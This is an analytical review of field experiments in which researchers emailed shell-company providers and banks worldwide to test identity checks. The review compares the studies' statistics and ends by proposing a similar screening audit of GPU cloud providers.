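In the international sample, p, the chance that an approach succeeds, was 8.4 percent, so the average number of approaches needed for a first success was 1 ÷ 0.084, or about 12. This formula assumes that approaches are independent and equally likely to succeed. The probability that the first success comes on approach k is then p(1 − p)^(k−1), and the average of k is 1 ÷ p.

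The number of emails a buyer needs varies widely around the average. With p at 8.4 percent, half of buyers would have an offer by their eighth email, while one in ten would still have none after 26. These figures assume that buyers pick providers at random. Someone who asked around, or who noticed that certain kinds of firm never ask for a passport, would need far fewer attempts.

The count also favors the industry because it treats every unanswered email as a refusal. This makes the American count of 10.9 look close to the international count of 12. If only replies are counted, a buyer would need an average of 2.4 in the American sample and 6.1 in the international one. The count over all emails better measures a buyer's effort, but emails are so easy to send that the count over replies may be closer to how hard the search would feel.

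### Did providers react to riskier customers?

The table shows the main results for the international sample as percentages of all emails sent in each version. The shopping count in the last column is calculated from the unscreened offers in the column beside it.

| Version of the email | Emails | No reply | Refusal | Certified identification | Unscreened offer | Shopping count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
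| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1 | 10.1 | 15.3 | 5.4 | 18.5 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6 | 8.4 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Mentions FATF rule | 391 | 48.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Mentions penalties | 383 | 49.6 | 7.6 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 13.2 |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 49.9 | 12.3 | 14.2 | 6.0 | 16.6 |

The terrorism profile had the clearest effect. Unscreened offers fell by more than a third internationally and by about half in the American sample, from 11.1 to 5.7 percent. Providers screened mainly by not answering (soft screening), rather than by refusing or asking for better documents. Many silent firms probably never answer foreign strangers, but random assignment spread such firms evenly across the versions, so they can't explain the extra 13 points of silence.

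The corruption profile also got fewer replies, but just as many unscreened offers. In *Global Shell Games*, the book that followed, Findley, Nielson and Sharman suspect a "collusion effect", in which careful firms drop out when the risk rises and careless ones carry on. The table fits this explanation. The careful firms' silence would not have made it harder for a corrupt official to get an anonymous company.

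Findley and colleagues' own counts hardly support their conclusion that providers who replied to the corruption profile were less likely to ask for certified identification than those who replied to the baseline. As a share of all emails, such requests fell from 18.9 to 15.2 percent, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard in a simple comparison of proportions (p ≈ 0.08). As a share of replies, they fell from 34 to 33 percent, so most of the apparent drop in compliance is a drop in replies.

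The emails that signalled corruption risk did not change the rate of unscreened offers by a statistically significant amount, but they may still have had an effect. With this many emails, the margin of error on the difference between the corruption and baseline versions is about three percentage points either way. The data therefore rule out a large effect but not a moderate one, such as a fall of three points, which would be nearly as large as the fall for terrorism.

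The choice of baseline may also have made providers look less sensitive to risk than they are. The "low-risk" consultant was a stranger who wanted secrecy and lower taxes and preferred to deal by email. A cautious firm might already have distrusted him, so the corruption profile would have changed its response less. An innocuous baseline, such as a local shopkeeper forming an ordinary business, might have produced a bigger contrast.

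The experiment also cannot show which part of a profile providers reacted to, because the terrorism version changed the customer's nationality, residence, line of work and apparent religion at once. Some providers may have recognised the warning signs in the FATF's guidance, and others may just have avoided a man with an Arabic name. Both would result in no reply, but only the first is the risk-based screening that the rules require.

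### Did rules, penalties or money matter?

Telling providers about the FATF's identification rule had no significant effect on unscreened offers, and neither did mentioning penalties. But in the American sample, mentioning the IRS cut unscreened offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. Again, the drop came largely from more firms not replying, with non-response rising from 73 to 80 percent. Sharman notes that the IRS did not actually enforce any such standard. American firms may have reacted because the IRS, unlike the FATF, has power over them, which would suggest that a rule needs a credible local enforcer.

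*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reprints sample emails. In those that mention the FATF, the consultant says that it requires disclosure, then adds that he would prefer not to give detailed personal information. The provider therefore learned about the rule from a customer who hoped to avoid it. A letter from a regulator might have quite a different effect, so the other results don't show that informing firms about rules is useless.

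The researchers' accounts conflict on what providers already knew. The book describes firms as flouting the standards while fully aware of them, but Allred and colleagues report that, in a survey after the audit, roughly 70 percent of firms did not know the global standards. If so, ignorance was common, even if a sentence in a customer's email did not correct it.

The audits do not show that offering more money made it easier for a buyer to stay anonymous. Findley and colleagues write that a significant proportion of providers "can be bribed to flout international rules", because requests for certified identification fell from 18.9 to 14.2 percent when buyers offered extra payment. But unscreened offers also fell, from 8.7 to 6.0 percent, although that change was not statistically significant. If money had bought anonymity, unscreened offers should have risen. Some firms may have accepted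 a plain copy of identification instead of a certified one, while others grew suspicious.

Several smaller effects also differ between publications. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, mentioning penalties made providers significantly less likely to reply and to comply, while posing as an American customer had no significant effect on compliance. In the book, posing as an American customer significantly reduced compliance. With a dozen versions and five possible outcomes, a few comparisons will pass the usual one-in-twenty threshold by chance. When Allred and colleagues corrected for this, many of their results were no longer significant. The terrorism effect is easier to trust because it appeared in both samples.

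### Tax havens and rich countries

The project's best-known finding is that providers in tax havens were more careful than those in rich countries. In the first report, the shopping count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries, so an anonymous company was about three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a rich country. Allred and colleagues examined the pattern more closely with data on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, using only emails from the low-risk consultants.

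| Location of provider | No reply | Certified identification | Unscreened offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 33.5% | 36.5% | 4.8% |
| OECD countries | 46.6% | 13.3% | 13.1% |
| Developing countries | 55.5% | 9.6% | 7.9% |

Providers in tax havens did best on both measures. They also replied more often than anyone else, so ignoring foreigners doesn't explain their result. This agrees with Sharman's earlier solo study. The ranking of the other two groups depends on the measure. Providers in developing countries made fewer unscreened offers than those in the OECD, but they also asked for certified identification less often. The first report's claim that poor countries did better than rich ones is therefore much less well supported than the finding about tax havens.

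Researchers cannot randomly assign firms to countries, so these comparisons show a difference but not its cause. Regulation is a likely cause. Sharman observed that nearly all offshore centres regulated corporate service providers, while the United States and Britain did not. Allred and colleagues add that small havens depend on selling companies and have little power to resist if the FATF blacklists them. But the firms may differ in other ways. A provider in the Cayman Islands depends on foreign clients and has a procedure for them, whereas a small law office in Ohio may never have had a foreign client.

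Allred and colleagues found that a country's FATF grades, which rate how well it meets the FATF's recommendations, were a poor guide to how its firms behaved. Grades on the two recommendations about checking customers predicted almost nothing, and the grade on company ownership explained less than 4 percent of the variation. In the 2022 paper by Findley and colleagues, a more detailed index of the laws in force in 2010 explained about 17 percent, so laws seem to matter somewhat.

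The rankings of individual countries are much less reliable than the comparison of groups. The first report ranks places with as few as 25 approaches, and in eight of them, including Jersey, Denmark and the Cayman Islands, no firm made an unscreened offer. If a country's true rate of unscreened offers equalled the international average of 8.4 percent, there would be about an 11 percent chance of finding none in 25 approaches. With dozens of countries in the ranking, some of the zeros could be due to luck.

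### Why the publications give different totals

The publications about the first round largely reuse one body of emails, so they are not several independent experiments. Griffith University's *Global Shell Games* (2012) announced the first report in September of that year. That report counts 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. The book counts 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, presumably after minor corrections.

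The 2022 paper counts only 7,146 emails, probably because it leaves out those with no recorded outcome. In the first report, the totals for the five American versions add up to 3,021 emails, but the outcomes listed beside them add up to 2,996, which is exactly the American total in the 2022 paper.

The journal articles each use part of the data. The 2013 article covers 1,264 firms. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2015), in *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law*, use 1,793 firms in 177 countries plus the 1,722 in the American sample, for a total of 3,515. This is consistent with the "more than 3,500" solicitations in their summary for the journal's website, *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*. Allred and colleagues report 2,280 emails in one place but a total of 2,161 in their comparison of country groups, and they do not explain the difference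 of 119.

Different definitions also produce different headline figures. Allred and colleagues write that a criminal would succeed within four attempts on average, a third of the number in the first report. They count partially compliant replies along with unscreened offers, which together make up 25.5 percent of emails, or one in every 3.9. But a provider that keeps a plain copy of a passport has some record of its customer, even if the copy is easier to fake. If only unscreened offers are counted, their data give about one in 11, in line with the rest of the project. *Does International Law Matter?*, by Baradaran, Findley and colleagues, describes roughly one in seven actors as willing to break the rules. That is between the 9 percent of all emails and the 22 percent of replies that led to unscreened offers, so it presumably uses another subset or denominator.

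### The repetition in 2020–21

A decade later the team repeated the experiment, making just over 5,400 approaches for shell companies. Findley and colleagues compare the two rounds. The team also made about 13,000 approaches for a separate study of bank accounts.

| Outcome, as share of approaches | First round | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
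| Uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Unscreened offer | 8.7% | 10.0% |

The shopping count fell from about 11 to 10, a change too small to rely on given that the published shares for the second round add up to 101 percent. The larger changes were a drop of more than 40 percent in requests for certified documents and a rise in refusals.

It is hard to say whether individual firms had become laxer, because the two rounds did not cover the same set of firms. The researchers searched more thoroughly the second time and may have picked up more firms that serve only local customers. Some providers had also closed, including Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm whose leaked files became the Panama Papers. Following the same firms through both rounds could show whether their behaviour had changed. The comparison shows no sign of improvement, even though governments tightened the rules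 on company ownership during much of the decade.

Findley and colleagues speculate that the public ownership registers promoted by Britain and the EU may partly explain the result. Nobody checked the declarations in these registers against documents, and one entry in the British register listed a Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". The audit measured only requests for proof of identity, so providers got no credit for the registers. Findley and colleagues do not say whether that is a flaw in the registers, the audit or both.

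### From an emailed offer to a real company

None of the thousands of emails in Global Shell Games led to a purchase. Once a provider had said which documents it required, the consultant thanked it and said he no longer needed a company. A provider that offered a company without requiring identification might still have asked for a passport when the customer came to pay.

Allred and colleagues think providers are unlikely to change their requirements later in a sale. They report that Sharman had earlier pursued enquiries with 45 firms to the last step, and none changed its requirements. Providers also told the team in interviews that they state all their requirements early because surprises annoy customers and delay the sale. Good Authority reports that a journalist's test in 2012 had the same result. A firm in Belize asked for identification, and one in Delaware supplied the company without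 any questions. Still, Sharman completed only three purchases and the journalist two. This is reasonable evidence for a cheap, standard product that a firm can deliver in a day, but it would be weaker evidence for a product with weeks of negotiation between the first email and the contract, such as a large order of computing power.

The team wrote only in English and only by email, which people in the industry had told them was normal practice. They warn against applying the results to customers who telephone or visit. They believe their sample understates the problem, because firms that are easy to find online are also easy for regulators to find. The Google searches also turned up many law firms with little interest in foreign customers. In the American sample, law firms answered 17 percent of emails, while specialist incorporation services answered 56 percent. Excluding firms that were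 not really in the market would raise the rate of unscreened offers.

A request for documents is also only the first step in finding the owner. *Global Shell Games* opens with a cargo plane that Thai forces seized in 2009 while it was carrying 35 tons of weapons from North Korea to Iran. The company that had hired the plane was registered in New Zealand, and its only director was a 28-year-old cook at a Burger King in Auckland. An incorporation service had paid her to sign papers, and she knew nothing about the weapons. A certified copy of her passport would have been genuine but would have led investigators to the wrong person. *Signatures for Sale*, a World Bank report by Nielson and Sharman, examines how such nominees hide the people who really control a company. The coding in *Global Shell Games* did not test whether providers would detect a nominee, since a provider that asked the consultant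 for a notarised passport counted as compliant whether or not it would have checked that he was the real owner.

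## What happened when researchers' companies asked the world's banks for accounts?

In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks, having earlier tested firms that sell shell companies. They legally formed a dozen companies, some in countries that regulators consider risky, and sent 15,563 emails to about 5,000 banks asking for a corporate account. Banks answered 22.7 percent of the emails. They treated the riskiest-looking companies somewhat differently, mainly by ignoring or refusing them. A company's revenue made no detectable difference to how banks responded. In the first round of emails, about two-thirds of the banks willing to open an account did not ask for the owner's identity document.

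The bank study is a closer model for compute providers than the shell-company audits are. The customer was a company rather than a person, the bank would keep serving it after opening the account, and the banks had compliance staff and written procedures.

### The companies and their emails

Under FATF guidance, a company takes on part of the risk of its home country. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman 2021), a conference draft of the study, explains how the researchers used this principle to vary the buyer's risk. Their baseline companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Others came from the United Kingdom and the United States, where they formed one company in Delaware, which has a reputation for secrecy, and one in California. The British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented tax havens. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh, which rank 137th and 146th of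 180 countries on an index of perceived corruption, represented corruption risk. Pakistan represented terrorism risk. The researchers formed a trust there, and they told the banks that they were still trying to form a company two years later.

Research assistants wrote to the banks under their own names as representatives of the companies. Each email gave the company's name and home country and described it as a consultancy working in two fields, drawn from a set of five that included education and feasibility studies. It requested an account that could send and receive international transfers, and asked what it would cost, how long it would take to open and which documents the bank would need. All of this was true, and one of the three researchers was the companies' beneficial owner.

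The email also stated the company's revenue over five years, which the researchers set at random to more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. The top figure was the owner's total research funding. *A Field Experiment on Regulatory Compliance in the Finance Industry* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2020), an earlier paper with results from the first round, gives the levels as $250,000, $2.5 million and $25 million. In both accounts, the highest stated revenue was at least sixty times the lowest.

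Some emails contained one or more of five extra passages:

- **Standards:** international rules require the bank to identify the beneficial owner.
- **Norms:** the company wants to follow global standards to protect its reputation.
- **Penalties:** breaking the global rules may bring penalties.
- **Domestic enforcement:** the country's own central bank requires the owner's identity and may punish a bank that does not obtain it.
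- **Secrecy:** the owner will not disclose his identity.

Each of the five passages could be included or left out, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The researchers had hoped to offer extra payment for opening an account without documents, as in the shell-company audit, but dropped the idea because making such an offer to a bank is illegal in some countries.

Half of all approaches included none of the five passages. These were split evenly between the Australian and New Zealand companies and the British ones. The researchers expected banks to treat the two groups much the same. They made both groups large because every risky profile is compared with this same baseline, so measuring it precisely makes every comparison more precise.

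### Which firms received them

The researchers started from the membership list of SWIFT, the message network that banks use for international transfers. The list had about 34,000 entries, including subsidiaries and branches. Assistants found email addresses for roughly 5,000 of them, covering the headquarters banks and a random sample of branches in each country. The list is a much better sampling frame than the Google searches used in the shell-company audits, because a bank outside SWIFT can hardly offer what the emails asked for.

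Each bank received three approaches at least three months apart, so that staff would be less likely to connect them. The researchers wrote ten versions of the basic email and ten subject lines, and chose among them at random. They grouped the banks by type of country, whether the office was a headquarters or a branch, whether regulators considered the bank important to the global financial system, and whether it had answered an earlier test email. They then assigned the companies at random within each group, which gave every company a similar mix of banks.

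The total of 15,563 approaches is higher than the roughly 13,000 in their 2022 paper on shell companies, perhaps because that figure covers a different part of the project.

The team also wrote to about 7,000 intermediaries, corporate service providers that often arrange bank accounts as well. In 2020 the team planned to approach each one three times, but by the 2021 draft it had approached each once.

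### How the researchers coded the replies

Two assistants coded each exchange, as in the shell-company audit. The four outcomes were no response, refusal, a compliant offer and a non-compliant offer. An offer was compliant if the bank asked for the beneficial owner's government photo ID or asked to verify the owner's identity in person, and non-compliant otherwise.

This standard was looser than the one in the shell-company audit, which required a certified copy. Findley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that perhaps one bank in a thousand would have complied on a strict reading of the FATF's rules. They also wrote then that they had relaxed the definition partly in response to the early replies. In the 2021 draft, they say they did this before filing their analysis plan. Changing a measure after seeing results can bias a study towards the conclusion its researchers want, but this change made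 the banks look better, which works against the study's critical conclusion.

The bank study was a harder test in another respect, because an assistant wrote on behalf of an owner who stayed in the background. The consultant in the shell-company audit was buying for himself, so "your passport" meant the owner's passport. When a bank asked the assistant for "your passport", the assistant had to find out whose it meant, and the coders counted the offer as non-compliant if the bank never specified the owner after repeated follow-up. In about a third of the replies in which banks requested identity documents, they did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's.

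Many of the non-compliant banks still checked someone's identity. In the first round, banks were particularly keen to identify the company's director and the person who would sign for the account. Both can be nominees, so these checks could still leave the owner anonymous. They are a form of screening, however, so the banks' rate of non-compliance is not directly comparable with the rate of unscreened offers in the shell-company audit.

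### Why most banks did not answer

Before the experiment, the researchers sent every bank a harmless enquiry asking whether it served international customers and whether a corporate account could later handle card payments. About 75 percent of banks did not respond, according to the 2021 draft, or 70 percent according to the 2020 paper. The draft gives the non-response rate for intermediaries as 60 percent in one place and 55 percent in another.

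In the main experiment, 77 percent of approaches to banks got no answer, only slightly more than in the test, so most of the silence probably had little to do with the companies' risk. The researchers conclude that a large majority of the silent banks were "never-responders", which don't answer foreign strangers at all, rather than "soft-screeners", which ignore the ones they distrust. That is plausible, but one unanswered email can't show that a bank never answers. A cautious bank might also have found the test email suspicious, since it too came from an unknown sender asking about international accounts.

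The researchers then randomly picked 95 of the banks that had not replied and telephoned them during local office hours. They reached fewer than 24. Some staff spoke little English. The team had the wrong email address for some banks, and one bank had fired the employee who received the message. A few banks, in Papua New Guinea, Switzerland and Austria, said they could not open accounts for foreign companies or had to see the customer in person. The calls suggest that disorganisation caused much of the silence, but the team reached too few banks to estimate how much.

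### How many banks would have opened an anonymous account?

The 2020 paper gives the clearest counts. About 5,000 first-round approaches received roughly 1,000 replies, of which 173 were compliant offers and 328 were non-compliant offers, so the remaining half were refusals. Findley and colleagues had expected banks to do better because governments have regulated them against money laundering for decades.

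By the same arithmetic as the Dodgy Shopping Count, a buyer would need to write to about 15 banks on average (5,000 ÷ 328), or hear back from about three, to get a non-compliant offer. Finding an untraceable company took a similar number of emails, 12. But some of these banks would have wanted a director's passport, so the buyer might also have needed a nominee.

In the first round, banks' responses varied by location. Banks in offshore centres answered about 30 percent of emails, compared with about 18 percent elsewhere. Banks in OECD countries made fewer compliant offers than the others and refused more often. Banks in developing countries made the most non-compliant offers, whereas sellers of shell companies there had followed the rules about as well as those in rich countries.

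### What risk and revenue changed

The table compares what the researchers predicted in their 2020 paper with the effects they reported for banks in 2021. All changes are relative to the baseline.

| Feature of the approach | Predicted | Reported in the 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|
| British company | No change | More silence |
| American company | More silence and refusals, more compliant offers, fewer non-compliant ones | More silence |
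| Tax-haven company | Same as for an American company | More silence, fewer compliant offers |
| Company from a country with high corruption | More silence and refusals, fewer compliant offers | More silence |
| Pakistani trust or company | More silence and refusals, fewer offers of both kinds | As predicted |
| Owner demands secrecy | Same as for Pakistan | As predicted, though the rise in silence was only weakly significant |
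| Any of the other four passages | Little change | Little change |

The two approaches that looked most dangerous both led banks to turn the customer away. Findley and colleagues conclude that banks simply accept or reject customers and do not adjust their identity checks to the customer's risk. They support this by saying that the high-risk approaches made no difference to compliance, but their results a few sentences earlier show that compliant offers fell. The same statement appears in the 2020 paper, where it matched the first-round data, and was probably carried over from there. The fall in compliant offers still supports their main point, because banks did not ask riskier customers for proof of identity more often.

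*What Have We Learned from Hosting Two Years of Empirical AML Research* (2021), the Central Bank of The Bahamas' review of the conferences where the team presented the work, reports that most firms either accepted every approach or declined every one, apart from some sensitivity to terrorism risk. If so, most banks are either strict or lax, and a criminal only needs to find a lax one. The draft's main tests don't establish this, because they compare average responses to different companies and don't follow the same bank across its three emails.

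#### How small were the effects?

In the 2021 draft, the researchers called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists publicized this strong version in *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, reporting that risk made "almost no difference". Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) softened their claim in the final abstract, given in *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, which describes banks as "moderately responsive to risk", with small effects, and not responsive to reward.

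The text of the 2021 draft reports the direction and statistical significance of each effect but not its size in percentage points. The sample sizes give a rough idea of what the study could detect. If the American, tax-haven, corruption and terrorism companies shared half of the approaches equally, each made about 1,950. Comparing one of these groups with the roughly 3,900 baseline approaches would usually have missed a difference of less than about two points in the share of emails answered, or less than about four points in the share of replying banks that made compliant offers. Only 17 percent of first-round replies were compliant, so banks' country-risk rules could have changed that rate by a fifth without producing a significant result.

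The finding on revenue is firmer. If each revenue level appeared in a third of the approaches, a difference of more than about 1.6 percentage points in the reply rate would probably have been significant. If banks favored companies with $30 million in revenue over those with $500,000, they did so only slightly.

At least one risk effect may have been large. In the first round, tax-haven companies received fewer compliant offers "by around 10 percent". This presumably means ten percentage points, since a tenth of a 17 percent rate would be far too small to reach significance with 1,000 replies. A ten-point fall would mean banks asked for the owner's identity about half as often when the company came from a tax haven, the opposite of what the rules intend. Early estimates that reach significance tend to be exaggerated, so the full effect may have been much smaller. However, the fall was still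 significant in 2021.

The researchers considered two explanations but doubted both. One was that banks check less themselves because they know tax havens check company owners carefully. The other was that some banks deliberately avoid questioning customers who want secrecy.

#### Intermediaries

The intermediaries reacted to risk even less than the banks did. The Pakistani trust and company got fewer replies, but the other outcomes did not change significantly. Demands for secrecy got fewer replies, slightly more refusals and fewer non-compliant offers.

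Two smaller effects were in the direction regulators want. Intermediaries made fewer non-compliant offers to companies from countries with high corruption, and fewer when the email mentioned the international standard. Neither factor had a significant effect in the earlier shell-company audit, so it is unclear whether such firms had become more careful, treat requests for bank accounts differently from requests for companies, or differed only by chance.

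### What scholars expected

Small effects are more interesting if informed people expected large ones, so the researchers described the planned experiment to 116 scholars of international political economy and asked them to forecast how often banks would respond, refuse and comply in each condition. The scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk, and predicted many more effects, and much larger ones, than the study found.

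This shows that the result was not obvious in advance, at least to academics. The researchers did not survey regulators or bankers, who might have predicted it more accurately. The survey may also have encouraged scholars to predict large effects, because anyone who sees a company from New Zealand beside one from Pakistan can tell that the difference is supposed to matter. A bank employee sees a single email among the day's other messages and has no such comparison.

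### Three explanations

The researchers tested their results against three accounts of how banks decide. The first, expected utility, treats a bank as if it weighed each customer's likely profit against the likely cost. It should accept a customer when

F > c + pL

where F is the expected fees, c the cost of checking the customer, p the probability that the customer causes trouble and L the resulting loss. Higher revenue should raise F, and a base in Pakistan should raise p, so both should change the bank's answer. Employees have similar incentives, since they can earn bonuses for new business and lose their jobs over a scandal. One senior banker told the researchers that the usual response to a lapse was to "reach out and throttle an underling".

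In their summary of the published article, Findley and colleagues judge that this account explains neither the weak response to risk nor the lack of response to revenue. The evidence against it is good but not conclusive. Even $30 million over five years is only $6 million a year, and many banks may not find a foreign company of that size worth the paperwork. A UK government review of money-laundering rules found that checks on a new client, especially a small business, can cost more than the client's business is worth. If c is greater than F for every company in the study, a calculating bank will refuse or ignore them all, so varying their revenue or risk will make little difference.

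Behavioural economics starts from the mental shortcuts people use instead of careful calculation. An employee might react to a vivid danger such as terrorism but overlook a less vivid one such as corruption, which resembles the pattern in the table. The researchers find that this explanation fits some of the results, but think it would in some cases predict larger effects than they observed.

The researchers prefer an explanation based on organisational routine. Large organisations handle recurring tasks with what they call scripts, which are standard ways of classifying and answering requests. Banks write manuals and checklists so that employees do not each decide for themselves which customers to accept. An employee who receives an enquiry about a corporate account sends the standard reply, whoever is asking. Many of the replies were generic and evidently came from templates. Routine could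 also explain why so many banks asked for the wrong person's passport, since a checklist can easily require one from whoever applies, but working out who really controls a company takes judgement.

The script explanation is weak because it can fit different results. In 2020 Findley and colleagues argued that scripts would make banks attentive to a company's country, presumably because a country list is easy to put in a manual. They also expected the extra passages to have little effect unless they demanded secrecy. By 2021 the researchers were citing weak reactions to country risk as evidence of scripts. The 2020 predictions about the passages did well, but those about American, tax-haven and high-corruption companies mostly failed.

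The results for intermediaries also fit the organisational account poorly. In 2021 the researchers predicted that intermediaries would respond more flexibly to risk than banks, because many are tiny firms with less need of manuals, but they responded less. Expected utility fits this result better, because regulators rarely punish intermediaries, so they have less to fear from a bad customer. The final abstract claims only "suggestive support" for the organisational account and "mixed evidence" for the others, which seems about right.

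#### Were the banks saving their checks for later?

Banks may instead assess risk later than the experiment could observe. The person who answers emails may send everyone the same list of documents, and the compliance department may examine a Bangladeshi company more closely once its application arrives. The researchers planned to open some accounts, transfer money between them and send an experienced former investigator to visit firms in seven financial centres, which would have tested this more directly.

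Inspections of banks' files suggest that many banks neglect the later checks too. Findley and colleagues cite a 2011 review by the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, which found that more than half of the banks it examined did not carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers. Some excused this by describing the customers as "very nice". The regulator referred two banks for possible enforcement. *Economic Crime Submission* (Sharman, Prelec and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about the banking and property industries, but its support is not fully independent because Sharman is also Findley's co-author.

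The country where a company was formed is also a weaker signal than the researchers' phrase "radically different" risks suggests. The terrorism profile in the shell-company audit had changed several facts about the customer at once. Here, the company was still an education consultancy and only its country changed. That makes the cause of any effect easier to identify, but it also gives a bank less reason to react.

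### Would uniform checks be a failure?

Banks' weak response to risk matters much less where nearly all of them are strict. A bank that demanded certified proof of ownership from every company would seldom open an anonymous account. It would still not fully comply with the rules, though, unless it also asked riskier customers for more, such as evidence of where their money came from.

Strict checks for everyone burden honest customers. They have to produce more paperwork, and a bank may turn away small or foreign companies because it decides they aren't worth the trouble. *‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (2024), a book chapter drawing on a South African study, treats such refusals as over-compliance. Risk-based checks are meant partly to spare ordinary customers this burden.

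The banks in the experiment applied lax checks fairly uniformly. A company from a country with high corruption faced much the same checks as one from New Zealand.

It is also uncertain how much a bank loses by ignoring a company's country. Research described by the Central Bank of The Bahamas found that ratings of countries' money-laundering risk disagreed widely, and that those based on the FATF's and the US State Department's assessments were even negatively correlated. Ratings of governments' creditworthiness, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly. Raters can check those against actual defaults, but no comparable record of money laundering exists. One index ranked Estonia the world's safest country while a single bank branch there was handling about a quarter of a trillion euros in anonymous Russian funds. The experiment therefore measured whether banks reacted to the signs of risk that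 regulators tell them to look for, and those signs may be a poor guide to which customers are criminals.

The demand for secrecy does not depend on any country rating. When an owner says he will not identify himself, the rules require a bank to refuse him, not to ask for a passport and open the account anyway. More banks did refuse in that condition, so the fall in compliant offers partly reflects banks following the rules.

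## How could such an audit be designed for compute providers?

The design proposed below has two linked parts, and its numbers are illustrative. In an enquiry study, about 300 providers would each receive two emails from small but real companies that differ in age, country, what they say about their owner and how many chips they ask about. In a purchase study, testers would rent a single chip for a couple of hours from providers that sell through a website. The companies can ask about orders big enough to fall under the US export rule, but their emails would show only the first stage of a sale. The purchase study would let testers observe a whole sale, although these rentals are far too small for the rule to cover.

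### Why the bank design needs changing

Every email in the bank study went to an inbox where an employee could, at least in principle, read it and judge the company. Some compute sales work the same way, but many go through self-service websites, where software takes the order and the form may have no field for the date the company was formed. Varying the company's age on such a site would show only that the form lacks that field. It would be more useful to measure what a customer must do to get access to a chip, which auditors can find out only by completing a purchase.

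Large orders go to sales staff, who do read emails and can react to what they say. The bank method suits these orders, but researchers can't afford to complete them. The cost of a rental is

cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks posted prices at 75 providers. In November 2026 the median on-demand price was $5.45 per chip-hour for the newest group of chips, which includes Nvidia's B200, and $1.60 for an older group that includes the H100. At those prices, four possible orders would cost:

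| Order | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 new chip for 2 hours | $5.45 | $10.90 |
| 8 new chips for 2 hours | $5.45 | $87.20 |
| 64 H100s for 30 days | $1.60 | $73,728 |
| 768 H100s for 30 days | $1.60 | $884,736 |

The last order, 96 servers of eight chips, totals about 12.16 million TPP, just over the 12 million at which the export rule can require a licence. Completing it at only 20 providers for a single month would cost nearly $18 million. This estimate is rough because the older group also contains cheaper chips than the H100, so a real H100 probably costs more than $1.60, while a discount for a big contract would lower the cost. Even with a discount, the order would exceed a research budget.

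For small purchases, staff time would cost more than renting the chips. Renting a whole eight-chip server 200 times would cost $17,440. If signing up, recording each step and closing the account took four hours per rental at $40 an hour, the labour would cost $32,000.

### Which providers to include

The bank researchers could start from SWIFT's membership list, but no equivalent list exists for compute providers. The best starting point is to merge the two market lists described earlier, SemiAnalysis's 323 providers and Viabandwidth's 588 operators, and remove duplicates.

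The overlap between the lists also gives a rough idea of how many providers both have missed. If the lists were independent samples of the same market, the total would be about

total ≈ (size of list A × size of list B) ÷ number on both

If 260 of SemiAnalysis's providers also appeared in the directory, for example, the estimate would be 323 × 588 ÷ 260, or about 730. The true figure would probably be higher, because lists tend to include the same well-known firms and miss the same obscure ones. The lists also go out of date quickly. Nanos and colleagues tracked 124 providers in October 2024, 169 in March 2025 and 209 that November. At least 114 of the 323 providers on the 2026 list were missing from it a year before, so the researchers should build the sampling frame just before they start writing to providers.

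Many of these firms could not sensibly answer the enquiry. Only 339 of the 588 operators in Viabandwidth's directory list the H100, though no other chip is listed by more. Restricting the sampling frame to firms that advertise H100s in English to foreign customers, and removing duplicates and dead websites, might leave about 300. This would exclude firms that sell only in Korean or only to local customers, and these firms may screen differently.

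Analysts disagree on how to categorize compute providers. Attwood (2025), in *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers*, profiles 14 firms under a definition that covers only specialists in GPU rental, but notes that one is technically a marketplace and another a traditional cloud company. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* describes a market map that includes brokers, platforms and aggregators as well as the clouds themselves. An audit of customer screening can settle the matter by sampling the sales desks and sign-up pages that deal with buyers, regardless of who owns the chips.

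Under that rule, resellers belong in the enquiry study. The researchers should note whether a reseller says that the data centre's owner will also want documents. Marketplaces usually have no salesperson to write to, so they belong in the purchase study, with one entry per marketplace regardless of how many machine owners list there. Two brands with the same parent company count separately only if they have separate sales teams.

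Any sampling frame will miss some sellers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* relays accounts of customers who sublet parts of the clusters they rent. These sellers may not advertise, so the results would describe only providers that an ordinary buyer can find.

The frame should also record each provider's size, because a few providers supply most of the market. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) estimated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that the 26 providers in the first edition of the SemiAnalysis rating accounted for about 90 percent of rented GPUs by volume. If those 26 screened every buyer and the other 274 in a frame of 300 screened nobody, only 9 percent of providers would screen, but they would supply about 90 percent of the computing power. The share of providers that screen matters more for a buyer who is free to shop around, while the share of computing power they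 supply better reflects an ordinary customer's experience. A study should include all of the largest firms so that it can report both.

### The companies behind the emails

Each enquiry would come from a legally registered company owned by one of the researchers or by a partner who has agreed to take part. The enquiries would vary in the company's age, its country of registration, the size of the order, and whether the email names the company's owner.

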